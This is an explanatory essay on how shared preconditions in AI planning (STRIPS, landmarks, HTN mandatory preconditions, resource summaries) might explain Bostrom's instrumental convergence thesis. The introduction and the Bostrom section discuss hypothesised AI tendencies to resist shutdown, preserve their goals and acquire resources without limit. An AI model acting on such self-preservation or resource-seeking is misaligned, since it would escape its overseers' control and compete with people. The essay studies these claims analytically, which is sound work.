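# Shared Preconditions in Planning as an Explanation of Instrumental Convergence

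## How planners represent actions, and what instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar means, such as money, access to equipment and continued operation. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, or what someone asked it to achieve. For example, a program that computes digits of pi and a program that runs a paperclip factory could both do more with extra computers, and neither gets anything done after someone switches it off. The claim matters to AI safety researchers because it suggests that an AI system might compete with humans for resources, or resist shutdown, even when its final goal looks harmless.

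Planning, an older branch of AI research, studies programs that work out a course of action in advance. Its researchers have developed exact ways to write down what an action requires and what it changes. Actions with little else in common often have the same requirements. For example, renting a concert hall and printing a newspaper both take money. A program that works backwards from a goal may therefore arrive at the same intermediate aims for unrelated goals, even though nobody designed it to value them. Shared requirements are a possible explanation of instrumental convergence.

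### Facts, actions and plans

Planning problems are usually described in a notation named after STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute program where it originated. The smallest unit is the *fact*, a statement about the world that is true or false in a given state, such as "the budget is available". A state is the set of facts that are true in it. An *action* has preconditions, the facts that must hold first, and effects. Its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. Spector's lecture slides, *Planning*, give the example of eating macaroni. The preconditions are having macaroni and being hungry. Eating adds the fact that there is macaroni in the stomach and deletes both preconditions. Many other actions, such as spending money, also use up what they require.

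Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, define all of this with sets. A domain is a pair (F, A) of finitely many facts F and actions A. Each action *a* has three subsets of F attached to it: prec(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* when prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it then leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

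A planning problem is a domain together with a starting state and a goal *g*, which is itself a set of facts. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that leads from the starting state to a state containing *g*. Any state containing *g* counts, so if the goal is a mounted tire, a plan that leaves the old tire in the road solves the problem just as well as one that puts it away. A *planner* is any system that produces plans, whether or not it also carries them out.

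### Working backwards from a goal

In the "Classical Planning" chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (2010) describe a car with a flat tire on its axle and a good spare in the trunk. The goal is to have the spare on the axle. They use one negative condition, that the flat is not on the axle. The table below replaces it with the positive fact "flat off axle", a substitution they describe, so that the example fits the definition above.

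| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the spare | spare on ground, flat off axle | spare on axle | spare on ground |
| Take the spare out | spare in trunk | spare on ground | spare in trunk |
| Take the flat off | flat on axle | flat off axle, flat on ground | flat on axle |
| Leave the car overnight | none | flat off axle | every fact that places a tire somewhere |

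The overnight action is there because the car stands in a bad part of town, where thieves take any tire they find.

Backward search begins with the description {spare on axle}, which is false at the start. Mounting the spare is the only action that adds this fact, so the planner makes it the last step and asks what must hold just before. The rule for that is

*g*′ = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ prec(*a*),

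which amounts to striking out what the action adds and writing in what it needs. The new description is {spare on ground, flat off axle}. Neither fact holds at the start, so both become *subgoals*: facts that a planner sets out to make true because a later step needs them. Taking the spare out of the trunk puts it on the ground, and applying the rule again gives {spare in trunk, flat off axle}. The spare is in the trunk already. To get the flat off the axle the planner picks the action of taking it off, and the description becomes {spare in trunk, flat on axle}, which is exactly how things stand. The search ends there. The planner found the steps last to first, so the plan runs: take the flat off, take the spare out, mount the spare.

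Leaving the car overnight would also have removed the flat from the axle, and it has no preconditions. But it deletes "spare in trunk", which was still in the description. Russell and Norvig count an action as relevant only if it contributes something to the current description and undoes nothing in it, so the planner rejects this action without predicting that the spare would be gone by morning.

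This procedure assigns no value to a tire lying on the ground. That condition enters the search because mounting the spare requires it, and mounting the spare then deletes it. If the planner had dealt with the flat before the spare, the first two steps of the plan would have been swapped, but the subgoals would have been the same.

Subgoals can also interfere with each other. *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (Tate) gives an example with three blocks. C starts on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. STRIPS takes the two halves of the goal in order. It clears A and puts A on B, then has to take A off again to move B, so its plan has five steps. Tate's program, INTERPLAN, used the conflict to guide the ordering and found a three-step plan. One part of a plan may destroy a condition that another part needs, such as the budget being available.

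Backward search is useful when there are many possible actions and the goal is specific. Russell and Norvig give the example of buying one particular book from an online seller. With ten-digit catalog numbers, there are 10 billion possible buying actions. A program searching blindly forward from the starting state would have to start listing them, while a program that starts from the goal finds the right one at once. But most systems at the time searched forward, because good estimates of the remaining distance to the goal are easier to compute for single states than for descriptions that cover many states. Only backward search works through explicit subgoals. A forward planner given the tire problem still returns a plan in which the spare reaches the ground and the flat comes off, because every plan has to satisfy its actions' preconditions, whichever direction the search ran.

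### From means-ends analysis to STRIPS

Reasoning from a goal to what it requires is much older than computers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon traced it back to Aristotle, thought it central to human reasoning, and built it into their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), dated December 30 of that year, describes the program. Newell and Simon called the method means-ends analysis. One compares what one has with what one wants, looks for something that reduces the difference, and, if it is not yet usable, makes that the next problem to solve. Spector reproduces their example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The parent needs to cover a distance, and a car can do that. The car needs a new battery, which a repair shop has, but the parent has to tell the shop about it and so needs a telephone. The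 telephone has no connection with nursery schools, and the parent would need it just as much to drive to a funeral.

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) adopted this strategy for a robot that had to navigate between rooms and push boxes, and combined it with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements. The theorem prover tried to prove the goal from a description of the current state. When it failed, the unfinished proof served as the "difference", and an action counted as relevant if its effects would let the proof continue. The preconditions of that action became the new subgoals.

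Their other contribution was to give each action two lists, one of the facts it adds and one of the facts it deletes. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed special axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the finished program, that Green's system might have to prove after every move of the robot that a given box was still where it had been. With the two lists, the planner assumes that anything not listed stays the same.

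This convention made planning manageable, and it came with assumptions that bear on instrumental convergence. Two decades later, *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) listed them: one action happens at a time, its effects are effectively instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. Under these assumptions, nobody will cut the power halfway through a plan, so a planner has no reason to guard against it. The real robot's surroundings often failed to match the plan, so Fikes and Nilsson added a monitor that worked out, for each point in a plan, which facts had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. The robot could then check after each step whether those facts held, and repeat a step or make a new plan if they did not.

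### Choosing among ways to do a task

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from tasks to perform, rather than from a state to reach as in STRIPS. Its first planner, NOAH, dates from 1975. Besides ordinary actions, HTN planning has *compound tasks*, which a planner must break into smaller tasks before they can be carried out. A *method* is one permitted way to break up a compound task. In the simplest version, where all steps come in a fixed order, a method pairs a compound task *c* with a sequence of tasks, and applying the method puts that sequence in *c*'s place. This process, called refinement, continues until only actions remain. The result is a solution if the actions can be applied one after another from the starting state and satisfy the goal, if the problem specifies one.

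Olz and colleagues use the example of a truck that has to get to location C. Their compound task get-to(C) has four methods: drive there from A, drive there from B, get to A and then drive from A, or get to B and then drive from B. If the truck is at A, the first method works, but the second fails because its precondition, that the truck is at B, is false. The fourth method contains another compound task, get-to(B), which a planner can refine into a drive from A to B. Because each get-to task can call on the others, the planner could also send the truck in circles before it arrives. The compound task has no explicit preconditions, so its requirements are implicit in the actions it is finally refined into.

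The two formalisms differ in what counts as a solution. STRIPS accepts any executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal, while HTN planning also requires the sequence to be derived from the methods. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, a proposal for a common input language, stress that HTN planning is not about reaching a described state, and that a problem may sensibly have no goal description. Their example domain has a compound task for delivering a package, with a single method that consists of getting to the package, picking it up, getting to the destination and dropping it. If the package is already at its destination, a STRIPS planner with the goal "package at destination" returns an empty plan, but an HTN planner with the task of delivering it must still include a pick-up and a drop, because the person who wrote the domain provided no other way to deliver.

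The modeller thus supplies the ways of doing a task, and the planner chooses among them. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) observes that this puts more of the solution into the problem description than was intended in classical planning. The added knowledge makes HTN planners fast on realistic problems. The International Planning Competition of 2000 disqualified an HTN planner, SHOP, because poorly written domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems, and a dispute followed over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. The modeller's role matters for instrumental convergence because, when the same subgoal appears in the HTN plans for many tasks, the world may require it or the modeller may have written it into every method out of habit.

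### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, approached the subject by asking how anyone could predict the behavior of a machine far more intelligent than a human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so his agents are very good planners. He first argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Knowing that a system is intelligent therefore reveals little about its final goals, though it may still reveal something about what the system will do to reach them.

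In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He discusses five such values and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In planning terms, they are candidates for *convergent subgoals*, which are subgoals that turn up for many different final goals. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about them earlier, called them "drives", a word that carries its own assumptions.

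| Convergent subgoal | Bostrom's reason for it | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | Software that can copy itself need not protect any one machine or body |
| Goal preservation | An agent that keeps its final goal will go on serving it | A change of goal may win the trust of others or save the cost of storing a complicated goal |
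| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information improve decisions | Reliable expert advice is available, or knowledge costs more than it brings |
| Better technology | It turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Developing or learning the technology costs more than it saves |
| Resources | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal once technology is mature | The agent cannot yet gather or use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

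As the right-hand column shows, Bostrom does not claim that every agent will want all five. His example for cognitive enhancement is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also warns that the thesis does not make an agent's actions easy to predict, since we can expect a superintelligent system to acquire resources without having any idea how it will do so.

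Bostrom's boldest example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. A STRIPS planner given that goal would produce a plan for 32 paperclips and stop, since the goal is then true. Bostrom's agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it weighs outcomes by their probability, and it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it has nothing better to do and acquiring more resources has no downside that matters to it, it can keep acquiring them to check its count again.

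Thirty years before Bostrom's paper, writers on planning were already using subgoals that resemble entries in his table. In the handbook chapter *Planning and Problem Solving*, Cohen (1982) notes that buying a piano requires two subgoals, Locate piano and Get money. An example about NOAH in the same chapter has the steps Go to coffee store and Get money. Getting money, which appears in both examples, resembles the last row of Bostrom's table, and Cohen needed no theory of the planner's inner workings to include it. But the piano buyer must have the money, whereas Bostrom claims only that resources improve an agent's chances, and a buyer who already has enough for the piano needs no more. This leaves open how much of instrumental convergence follows simply from the way plans are built.

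## What every plan for a goal requires

The strictest kind of shared precondition is a requirement that no plan for a goal can avoid. For example, if every possible way of staging a concert involved having money at some point, any planner that found a way to stage it would have a plan that involved having money, whatever the planner's design. Planning researchers have defined such requirements exactly and worked out how hard they are to find. In 2025 they published a count of how often one type occurs in standard test problems.

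### Landmarks

A *landmark* is a fact that is true at some point in every plan for a given goal from a given starting state. *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning* (Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, 2001) introduced the idea. If *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*ᵢ is the state after the first *i* actions of a plan, then a fact *L* is a landmark if, in every plan, *L* ∈ *s*ᵢ for at least one *i* from 0 up to the length of the plan.

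Since the starting and final states both count, every fact in the starting state or the goal is a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, add that if a problem has no plan, every fact is a landmark, because no plan avoids it. The interesting landmarks are those in solvable problems that are neither true at the start nor part of the goal.

Every plan for the flat-tire problem makes three facts true on the way to the goal. Two are "spare on ground" and "flat off axle", the preconditions of mounting the spare, which is the only action that puts the spare on the axle. The third is "flat on ground". A driver can get rid of the flat by taking it off or by leaving the car overnight, but thieves would then take both the flat and the spare, whether the spare was in the trunk or on the ground. So every plan includes taking the flat off, which puts it on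 the ground.

Keyder, Richter and Helmert, in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs*, call a landmark *causal* if it is part of the goal or if every plan contains an action that has it as a precondition. "Spare on ground" is causal, but "flat on ground" is not, because nothing later in the plan needs the flat to be there. Only causal landmarks can help explain instrumental convergence, since a side effect of every plan is not a means to anything. For example, every plan for a concert may make noise, but that gives no planner a reason to seek noise.

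According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a fact is typically a landmark because it is "a shared precondition" for reaching some other landmark. One can therefore look for landmarks by starting from a goal fact that is not yet true, collecting every action that adds it, and keeping the preconditions that all of these actions share. Those preconditions are also landmarks, and one can repeat the step from each of them. Keyder and colleagues express this idea as two rules. The requirements of an action are the union of the requirements of its preconditions, because all of the preconditions must hold before the action can be taken. The requirements of a fact are the fact itself plus the intersection of the requirements of all the actions that add it, because a plan can use any one of those actions.

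Because a landmark is a fact common to every plan for a goal, adding alternatives can remove landmarks. If a planner gains a new action, every old plan still works, but new plans may avoid a fact that all the old ones shared. No fact can become a landmark this way, as long as the problem was already solvable. Cohen's piano buyer must get money because buying is the only way to obtain a piano in that example. Someone who could also inherit, borrow or build one might not need money. Bostrom's agents are very good planners and presumably have more ways to reach a goal than a person does, so they should face fewer landmarks for the same goal.

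### When any one of several facts will do

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes a planner that uses landmarks to guide its search. It gives the example of a box that has to travel by plane from one city to another. If there is one plane, "box in plane" is a landmark. If there are two, neither "box in plane 1" nor "box in plane 2" is a landmark, because some plans use one plane and some the other. But every plan still has to put the box in one of the planes. This requirement is a *disjunctive landmark*, a set of facts at least one of which is true at some point in every plan.

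Much of what people mean by "resources" has this form. A concert promoter might pay with cash, a credit line or a sponsor's pledge. None of these is a landmark by itself, but having at least one of them might be. When Bostrom writes that resources serve almost any goal, he is referring to a broad category rather than a particular fact.

A disjunctive landmark can be uninformative, because joining one fact from each possible plan with "or" always produces one, even if the facts are unrelated. Keyder and colleagues note that a program searching for disjunctive landmarks needs some limit, such as a maximum size, or it could end up encoding all possible plans. Arguments in prose have the same problem. "Every plan needs resources" is an informative claim if we decide what counts as a resource before looking at the plans, but it can never be false if we expand the list of resources each time someone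 finds a plan that avoids everything on it.

Sometimes every alternative in the disjunction depends on the same earlier fact. Porteous and colleagues consider a package going from a post office in Los Angeles to one in Boston, again with two planes. The package reaches Boston airport when someone unloads it from either plane, and these two actions have no precondition in common. But loading it onto either plane requires it to be at the Los Angeles airport, so its being there is a landmark. A program that looks back only a fixed number of steps can miss such a fact, because whatever the number, one can construct a problem in which the shared precondition lies one step further back. Two plans that seem to have nothing in common may therefore still need the same thing early on. For example, a promoter who can hire either of two halls needs money first if both owners want a deposit.

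### Why landmarks are hard to find

A single plan that avoids a fact is enough to show that the fact is avoidable, but showing that it is a landmark requires ruling out every such plan. That may mean going through a great many states, since thirty true-or-false facts already allow more than a billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that recognizing landmarks is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class, and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

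The proof builds on a 1994 result by Bylander, who showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a STRIPS problem has a plan. It adds a bypass to an arbitrary STRIPS problem, which is a second route to the goal that always works and makes a new fact *L* true along the way. If the original problem has a plan, that plan reaches the goal without *L*, so *L* is not a landmark. If it has no plan, the bypass is the only way to the goal, so *L* is a landmark. A fast way to recognize landmarks would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any STRIPS problem has a plan. Recognizing landmarks is also no harder than deciding whether a plan exists, because if *L* is false at the start, one can remove every action that adds it and check whether any plan is left.

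These results concern the worst case, and many problems are much easier. Still, nobody can count on having a complete list of what a complicated goal strictly requires.

A fast test finds many landmarks. As before, it removes every action that adds *L*, but it also ignores all delete effects. Facts then stay true once they become true, which makes it easy to check whether the goal is reachable. The test applies every action whose preconditions hold, adds the new facts and repeats until no new facts appear, which takes at most as many rounds as there are facts. If the goal is unreachable even when delete effects are ignored, *L* must be a landmark. If the goal is reachable, the test is inconclusive. The tire problem has examples of both outcomes.

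| Fact tested | Actions removed | Goal reachable when nothing is deleted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare on ground | Take the spare out | No | Proved to be a landmark |
| Flat off axle | Take the flat off; leave the car overnight | No | Proved to be a landmark |
| Flat on ground | Take the flat off | Yes, by leaving the car overnight | Landmark missed |

The test misses the third landmark because, without delete effects, the spare stays where it was after the thieves take the flat. Money causes a similar problem. Without delete effects, a buyer still has the money after paying, so the test can show that a plan needs money but not that the money will run out and the plan will need more.

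Keyder and colleagues recovered part of the lost information by treating small sets of facts as units. On 35 block-stacking problems, an earlier method had found 1,444 causal landmarks in total. Using pairs of facts, they found on average about 5% more single-fact landmarks, and more than eight times as many landmarks when they also counted facts that must be true together. Most of the landmarks the earlier method missed in these problems were therefore combinations. Combinations also matter outside block-stacking. For example, a promoter may need the deposit and the permit on the same day.

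Programs first pick candidate landmarks and then test them. Hoffmann and colleagues use a road map on which a driver can get from A to D either through E or, by a longer route, through B and C. Their program looks for candidates along the quickest way to the goal, so it picks being at E. It then runs a fast test, finds that D is still reachable through B and C, and drops the candidate. People who think about what an AI system would need often skip the test. They imagine the most direct plan they can and mistake its requirements for requirements of the goal.

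### What must be true beforehand

A landmark only has to be true at some point in the plan. The tire problem requires the spare to be on the ground at some point, but the spare does not have to start there. When a task is part of a larger plan, it is often more important to know what must be in place before the task begins, because an earlier part of the plan will have to provide it.

Olz and colleagues defined this for the compound tasks of hierarchical planning. Let *E*(*c*) be the set of all states from which at least one way of carrying out the compound task *c* succeeds. The *mandatory preconditions* of *c* are the facts that all these states have in common:

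prec(*c*) = ⋂ *s*, taken over all states *s* in *E*(*c*).

If *E*(*c*) is empty, so that nobody can carry out *c* from any state, prec(*c*) is undefined.

If every way of doing *c* makes a fact true partway through, that fact is a landmark but not a mandatory precondition. Suppose hiring a hall takes money and the methods for this task include taking out a loan. The promoter will have money at some point but need not start with it. If the methods offer no way to raise money, the promoter must have it beforehand, and getting it becomes a subgoal for an earlier part of the plan.

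The definition covers every possible state, and *n* facts give 2ⁿ states, but a test for mandatory preconditions needs only one planning problem per fact. If *c* is possible when every fact is true but impossible when a single fact *f* is removed, *f* is a mandatory precondition. The test works because actions in this formalism require facts to be true and never require them to be false, so extra facts cannot prevent a plan from working. The state with every fact except *f* is therefore the most favorable state that lacks *f*, and if *c* is impossible there, it is impossible in every other state that lacks *f*.

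In the task get-to(C), for example, a truck eventually drives to location C from either A or B. The only facts are at(A), at(B) and at(C). The full state puts the truck in all three places at once, which is physically impossible but doesn't affect the test. The truck can still drive from B if at(A) is removed, from A if at(B) is removed, and from either if at(C) is removed. No single removal makes the task impossible, so the set of mandatory preconditions is empty.

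The task still requires the truck to be somewhere, because the truck cannot drive if all three location facts are false. *E*(get-to(C)) consists of the seven states in which at least one location fact is true. No location fact is true in all seven, so the definition, which covers only single facts, misses this requirement, which is a disjunction. Olz and colleagues point out that mandatory preconditions are necessary for carrying out a task but need not be sufficient. Here at(A) would be sufficient by itself, and so would at(B).

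Finding mandatory preconditions is as hard as planning with the same methods. It is PSPACE-complete if tasks cannot lead back to themselves through the methods, or can do so only through the last task of a method. In the general case, which includes tasks such as get-to, it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. There is again a faster approximation. It covers every sequence of actions that the methods can generate, including those that cannot be executed, and counts a fact if each sequence contains an action that requires the fact and no earlier action in the sequence adds it. Every fact it finds is a mandatory precondition if the task is possible. It can miss some, for example when the only sequence that does not meet this condition cannot be executed.

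"Beforehand" is ambiguous when an agent works on several tasks at once. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that has to ship an order and also carry out maintenance on its loading bay. The shipping method has the precondition that the bay is open, and maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. In the input language HDDL, the precondition has to hold at some moment before the method's first action, so the robot can check that the bay is open, close it, and then ship the order through the closed bay. Other planners require the precondition to hold immediately before the first action. In a version of the example with five actions, HDDL allows all 30 possible orderings, and the stricter reading allows 19.

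The two readings agree when all tasks come in a fixed order, as Olz and colleagues assume. Without a fixed order, an agent may have to keep a fact true until the task that needs it has begun. For example, a budget available on Monday is no use on Thursday if another project used it up on Tuesday.

### What a task must use and what it may use

Mandatory preconditions exclude conditions that only some ways of doing a task require. Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007) tracked both kinds. They wanted several agents to coordinate their plans without working out every detail first, so they attached a summary to each compound task. The summary includes *must* conditions, which apply however an agent carries out the task, and *may* conditions, which apply to at least one way of doing it. To save computing time, they built each summary from the methods immediately below the task. Olz and colleagues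 observe that this loses interactions deeper in the hierarchy.

The steps of a plan can be similarly divided into mandatory and optional ones. *Landmarks in Hierarchical Planning*, by Elkawkagy, Schattenberg and Biundo, gives the example of picking up a package, which has one method for ordinary goods, one for hazardous goods and one for valuables. All three include collecting a fee, so that step is mandatory. The permit and the insurance are optional, since only the method for hazardous goods requires a permit and only the one for valuables includes collecting insurance. This division depends on which methods are available. If only the method for hazardous goods could be used, the permit would become mandatory too, and if a new method involved no fee, collecting the fee would become optional. The paper's program removes methods that cannot work in a given problem, which left between 30 and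 37 of the original 51 methods on a set of transport problems.

John Thangarajah and Lin Padgham applied the distinction to quantities. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) describe the data structure that Thangarajah's group used in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*. It is a tree of an agent's goals, the plans for each goal and the subgoals of each plan, with a summary at every node. For resources, the summary gives a necessary amount, which the agent will use whichever plans it chooses, and a possible amount, which is the most it might use.

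Suppose an agent can deliver a parcel by van, using 10 liters of fuel and 20 dollars in tolls, or by train for 30 dollars. The necessary amount of money is 20 dollars and the possible amount is 30. For fuel, the necessary amount is 0 liters and the possible amount is 10. If the agent has plenty of fuel and 60 dollars, it can safely accept two deliveries. With 35 dollars it cannot complete both, and with 50 it can do so only if at least one parcel goes by van. Money is a necessary resource because both options cost money, but fuel is not, because the train option uses none. Plans that use different vehicles, roads and staff can still all cost money, which is one reason to expect so many plans to require it.

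The summaries were meant for everyday decisions, such as whether an agent should take on another goal. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) extended them with resource figures that change as the agent works, to measure progress toward a goal.

### How often strict requirements occur

Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, counted mandatory preconditions in benchmark problems from the International Planning Competition. They considered 26 domains, 24 from the 2020 competition and two added in 2023. In most domains they analyzed only the first problem, because the exact computation takes so long. The exception was a domain about assembling equipment, where they could analyze every problem. They excluded each problem's initial task,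 which represents the whole problem.

For each compound task and each fact that could matter to it, Olz and colleagues removed the fact from the full state and had a planner look for a way to carry out the task. If the first planner failed, they tried a second and then a third, allowing 30 minutes for each attempt and 15 days for each benchmark problem. Proving that no plan existed was the slow part, since planners mostly specialize in finding plans. They completed the analysis of compound tasks in 16 of the 26 domains. They also computed the preconditions of each method separately, which makes it possible to compare what one way of doing a task needs with what all the ways need.

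| Domain | Mean mandatory preconditions per compound task | Mean per method |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 0 | 1.68 |
| Entertainment | 0 | 1.20 |
| Factories | 0 | 0.84 |
| Lamps | 0 | 0.50 |
| Minecraft Regular | 0 | 0.85 |
| Depots | 0.36 | 1.87 |
| Rover | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| Transport | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Towers | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| Robot | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Assembly, first problem | 0.75 | 2.29 |
| Blocksworld | 0.86 | 2.64 |
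| Multiarm Blocksworld | 0.87 | 2.48 |
| Barman | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Childsnack | 1.25 | 2.59 |
| Woodworking | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Assembly, last problem | 2.32 | 2.60 |

In five of the 16 domains, no compound task has any mandatory precondition. Across the first problems of all 16, tasks average about 0.6 mandatory preconditions, while methods average about 1.7 preconditions. Among the five, the elevator domain has the largest gap. Its methods have 1.68 preconditions on average and as many as four, but its tasks have no mandatory ones, so any precondition of one method can be avoided by using another. This is the same pattern as in get-to(C), on a larger scale. If instrumental convergence depended on facts that every way of doing a task requires, these benchmarks would offer little support for it.

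In these domains, the fast approximation found every mandatory precondition of every compound task. It missed three mandatory preconditions of methods, all in the elevator domain. The tasks' mandatory preconditions could therefore be found from the methods and actions as the modellers had written them, without checking which sequences an agent could execute. The counts therefore depend heavily on how the modellers chose to write the domains.

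Some features of the evaluation push the numbers down. The facts are about particular objects, so if any of three trucks can do a job, no fact about a truck is mandatory, even though the job requires a truck. A count of requirements such as "some truck is available" would be higher. A task also scores zero by definition if one of its methods is to do nothing, as it might be for a truck that has already arrived. The first problem of a domain may also be unusual. In the assembly domain, the mean was 0.75 for the first problem, 2.30 for the fifteenth and 2.32 for the thirtieth.

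A more serious limitation is that these benchmarks were not designed to represent money or authority. A truck in the transport domain needs to be in the right place and have room for the package. Nobody has to pay for the trip or approve it, so the figure of 0.40 does not measure how often real deliveries depend on a budget or someone's approval. The figures also describe different ways of doing the same task, whereas instrumental convergence is about different goals, and the evaluation does not report whether the same facts recur across tasks. Requiring facts to be landmarks for every one of several goals would add another intersection, so the list could only get shorter.

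The evaluation also does not count facts that most but not all ways of doing a task need. Olz and colleagues define a looser notion, the *possible precondition*, a fact that at least one sequence of actions for the task needs and does not itself make true first. For get-to(C), all three locations qualify. But they used possible preconditions only to shorten the list of facts to test. They did not report how many there were, so their table does not distinguish a fact that nine out of ten methods require from one that none requires.

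## Means that many plans use and none strictly requires

If nine of the ten methods for a task require money, money is not a mandatory precondition, because a planner can use the tenth. But a planner with no particular reason to choose the tenth will usually need money. Bostrom likewise claims that resources are usually needed, not that every plan requires them. Testing such a claim requires measuring how many plans share a precondition.

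### Sharing by degree

For a task *t*, let *M*(*t*) be the set of methods for doing it, and let need(*m*) be the set of facts that must hold before method *m* can start. The *share* of a fact *f* within the task is the fraction of the methods that need it:

share(*f*, *t*) = |{*m* ∈ *M*(*t*) : *f* ∈ need(*m*)}| / |*M*(*t*)|.

If all the methods work, a fact with a share of 1 is mandatory. For several tasks, one can average these fractions, counting each task by the probability *p*(*t*) that it comes up:

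share(*f*) = Σ *p*(*t*) · share(*f*, *t*).

This is the probability that the planner will need *f* if it picks at random among the methods for whatever task it receives. The probability depends on how the planner chooses among methods and on how often each task comes up, much as the theorems about power-seeking depend on a distribution over goals.

### A survey, a clinic and an app

Suppose a small organization may have to run a survey, open a clinic or build an app. It has three methods for each task, and each method requires two facts to be true. "Access" means permission to use the city's records and computer systems.

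| Task | One method needs | Another needs | Another needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | money, access | money, staff | access, volunteers |
| Clinic | money, licence | money, partner | money, volunteers |
| App | access, money | access, staff | access, partner |

Six of the nine methods need money and five need access, but no fact appears in all nine. Every method for the clinic needs money, and every method for the app needs access, while the survey has no single mandatory precondition. Every method needs money *or* access, so the two form a disjunctive landmark for all three tasks. Withholding money from the organization would block only the clinic, withholding access would block only the app, and withholding both would block all three tasks.

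The number of methods that need a fact doesn't determine how much the organization gains by obtaining it. With only access, the organization cannot do any of the tasks. Adding money makes the survey and the app possible, adding staff or a partner makes only the app possible, adding volunteers makes only the survey possible, and adding a licence makes nothing possible. But if the organization starts with nothing, no single fact makes any task possible, because every method needs two. Even money, which two thirds of the methods need, is useless by itself. A planner has to look two facts ahead to see a reason for getting it. Money and access together make two tasks possible, and no other pair makes more than one possible.

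The mix of tasks matters as well. If all three are equally likely, the planner needs money 67% of the time and access 56% of the time. Now suppose that 80% of requests are for the app and 10% each for the survey and the clinic. The share of money is then

0.1 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 43%,

and the share of access is 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 87%.

| Fact | Methods that need it, of nine | Tasks it makes possible when added to access | Share, tasks equally likely | Share, app 80% of requests |
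|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 6 | 2 | 67% | 43% |
| Access | 5 | already there | 56% | 87% |
| Staff | 2 | 1 | 22% | 30% |
| Partner | 2 | 1 | 22% | 30% |
| Volunteers | 2 | 1 | 22% | 7% |
| Licence | 1 | 0 | 11% | 3% |

Money has a larger share than access whenever requests for clinics are more than two thirds as common as requests for apps. The number of surveys does not affect the comparison, because money and access each appear in two of the three survey methods.

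These figures assume that the planner picks methods at random, but real planners have preferences. With the app at 80% of requests, a planner that avoided money wherever possible would need it for only 10% of requests, while one that used money wherever possible would need it for all of them. The range for access is only 80% to 90%, because most of that figure comes from a task that requires access. The 87% for access is therefore fairly reliable, but the 43% for money depends heavily on the planner's preferences.

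People avoid preconditions that cause them trouble. *A Vocabulary for Indexing Plan Interactions and Repairs* (Hammond and Seifert, 1992) discusses someone who wants the newspaper from the sidewalk while it is raining. Fetching the paper requires going outside, which means getting wet. One remedy is a plan without that precondition, such as sending somebody else. Others are to wait for the rain to stop or to take an umbrella. Hammond and Seifert gave people six problems with this structure, and 93% of the answers fitted one of their listed strategies, though that figure covers all the strategies together. Likewise, a planner that has trouble obtaining money may use volunteers instead, and a smaller share of its plans will then use money.

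### Why money, access and time recur

So far the example has treated money as one fact among six, and no single fact was any use to an organization starting from nothing. But people accept real money in exchange for other things a plan needs. Suppose the organization gains an action for hiring staff, which requires money and adds "staff", and another for paying for a licence. If the budget is large enough, money alone now makes the survey possible, through hired staff, and the clinic possible, through a licence. If the city also sold access, money alone would be enough for all three tasks.

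Exchange also explains how money can become common in plans without being strictly required. New options never create landmarks for a goal that was already achievable, but each new thing for sale adds plans that use money. In a town where people can rent a hall, borrow one from a friend or meet in the park, no event strictly requires rent money, but many events use it.

But the organization cannot buy volunteers, since people it pays are staff, and a licensing office may refuse to sell a license to an unqualified applicant. Spending also uses up money, so a budget that would cover any one of the three tasks may not cover two.

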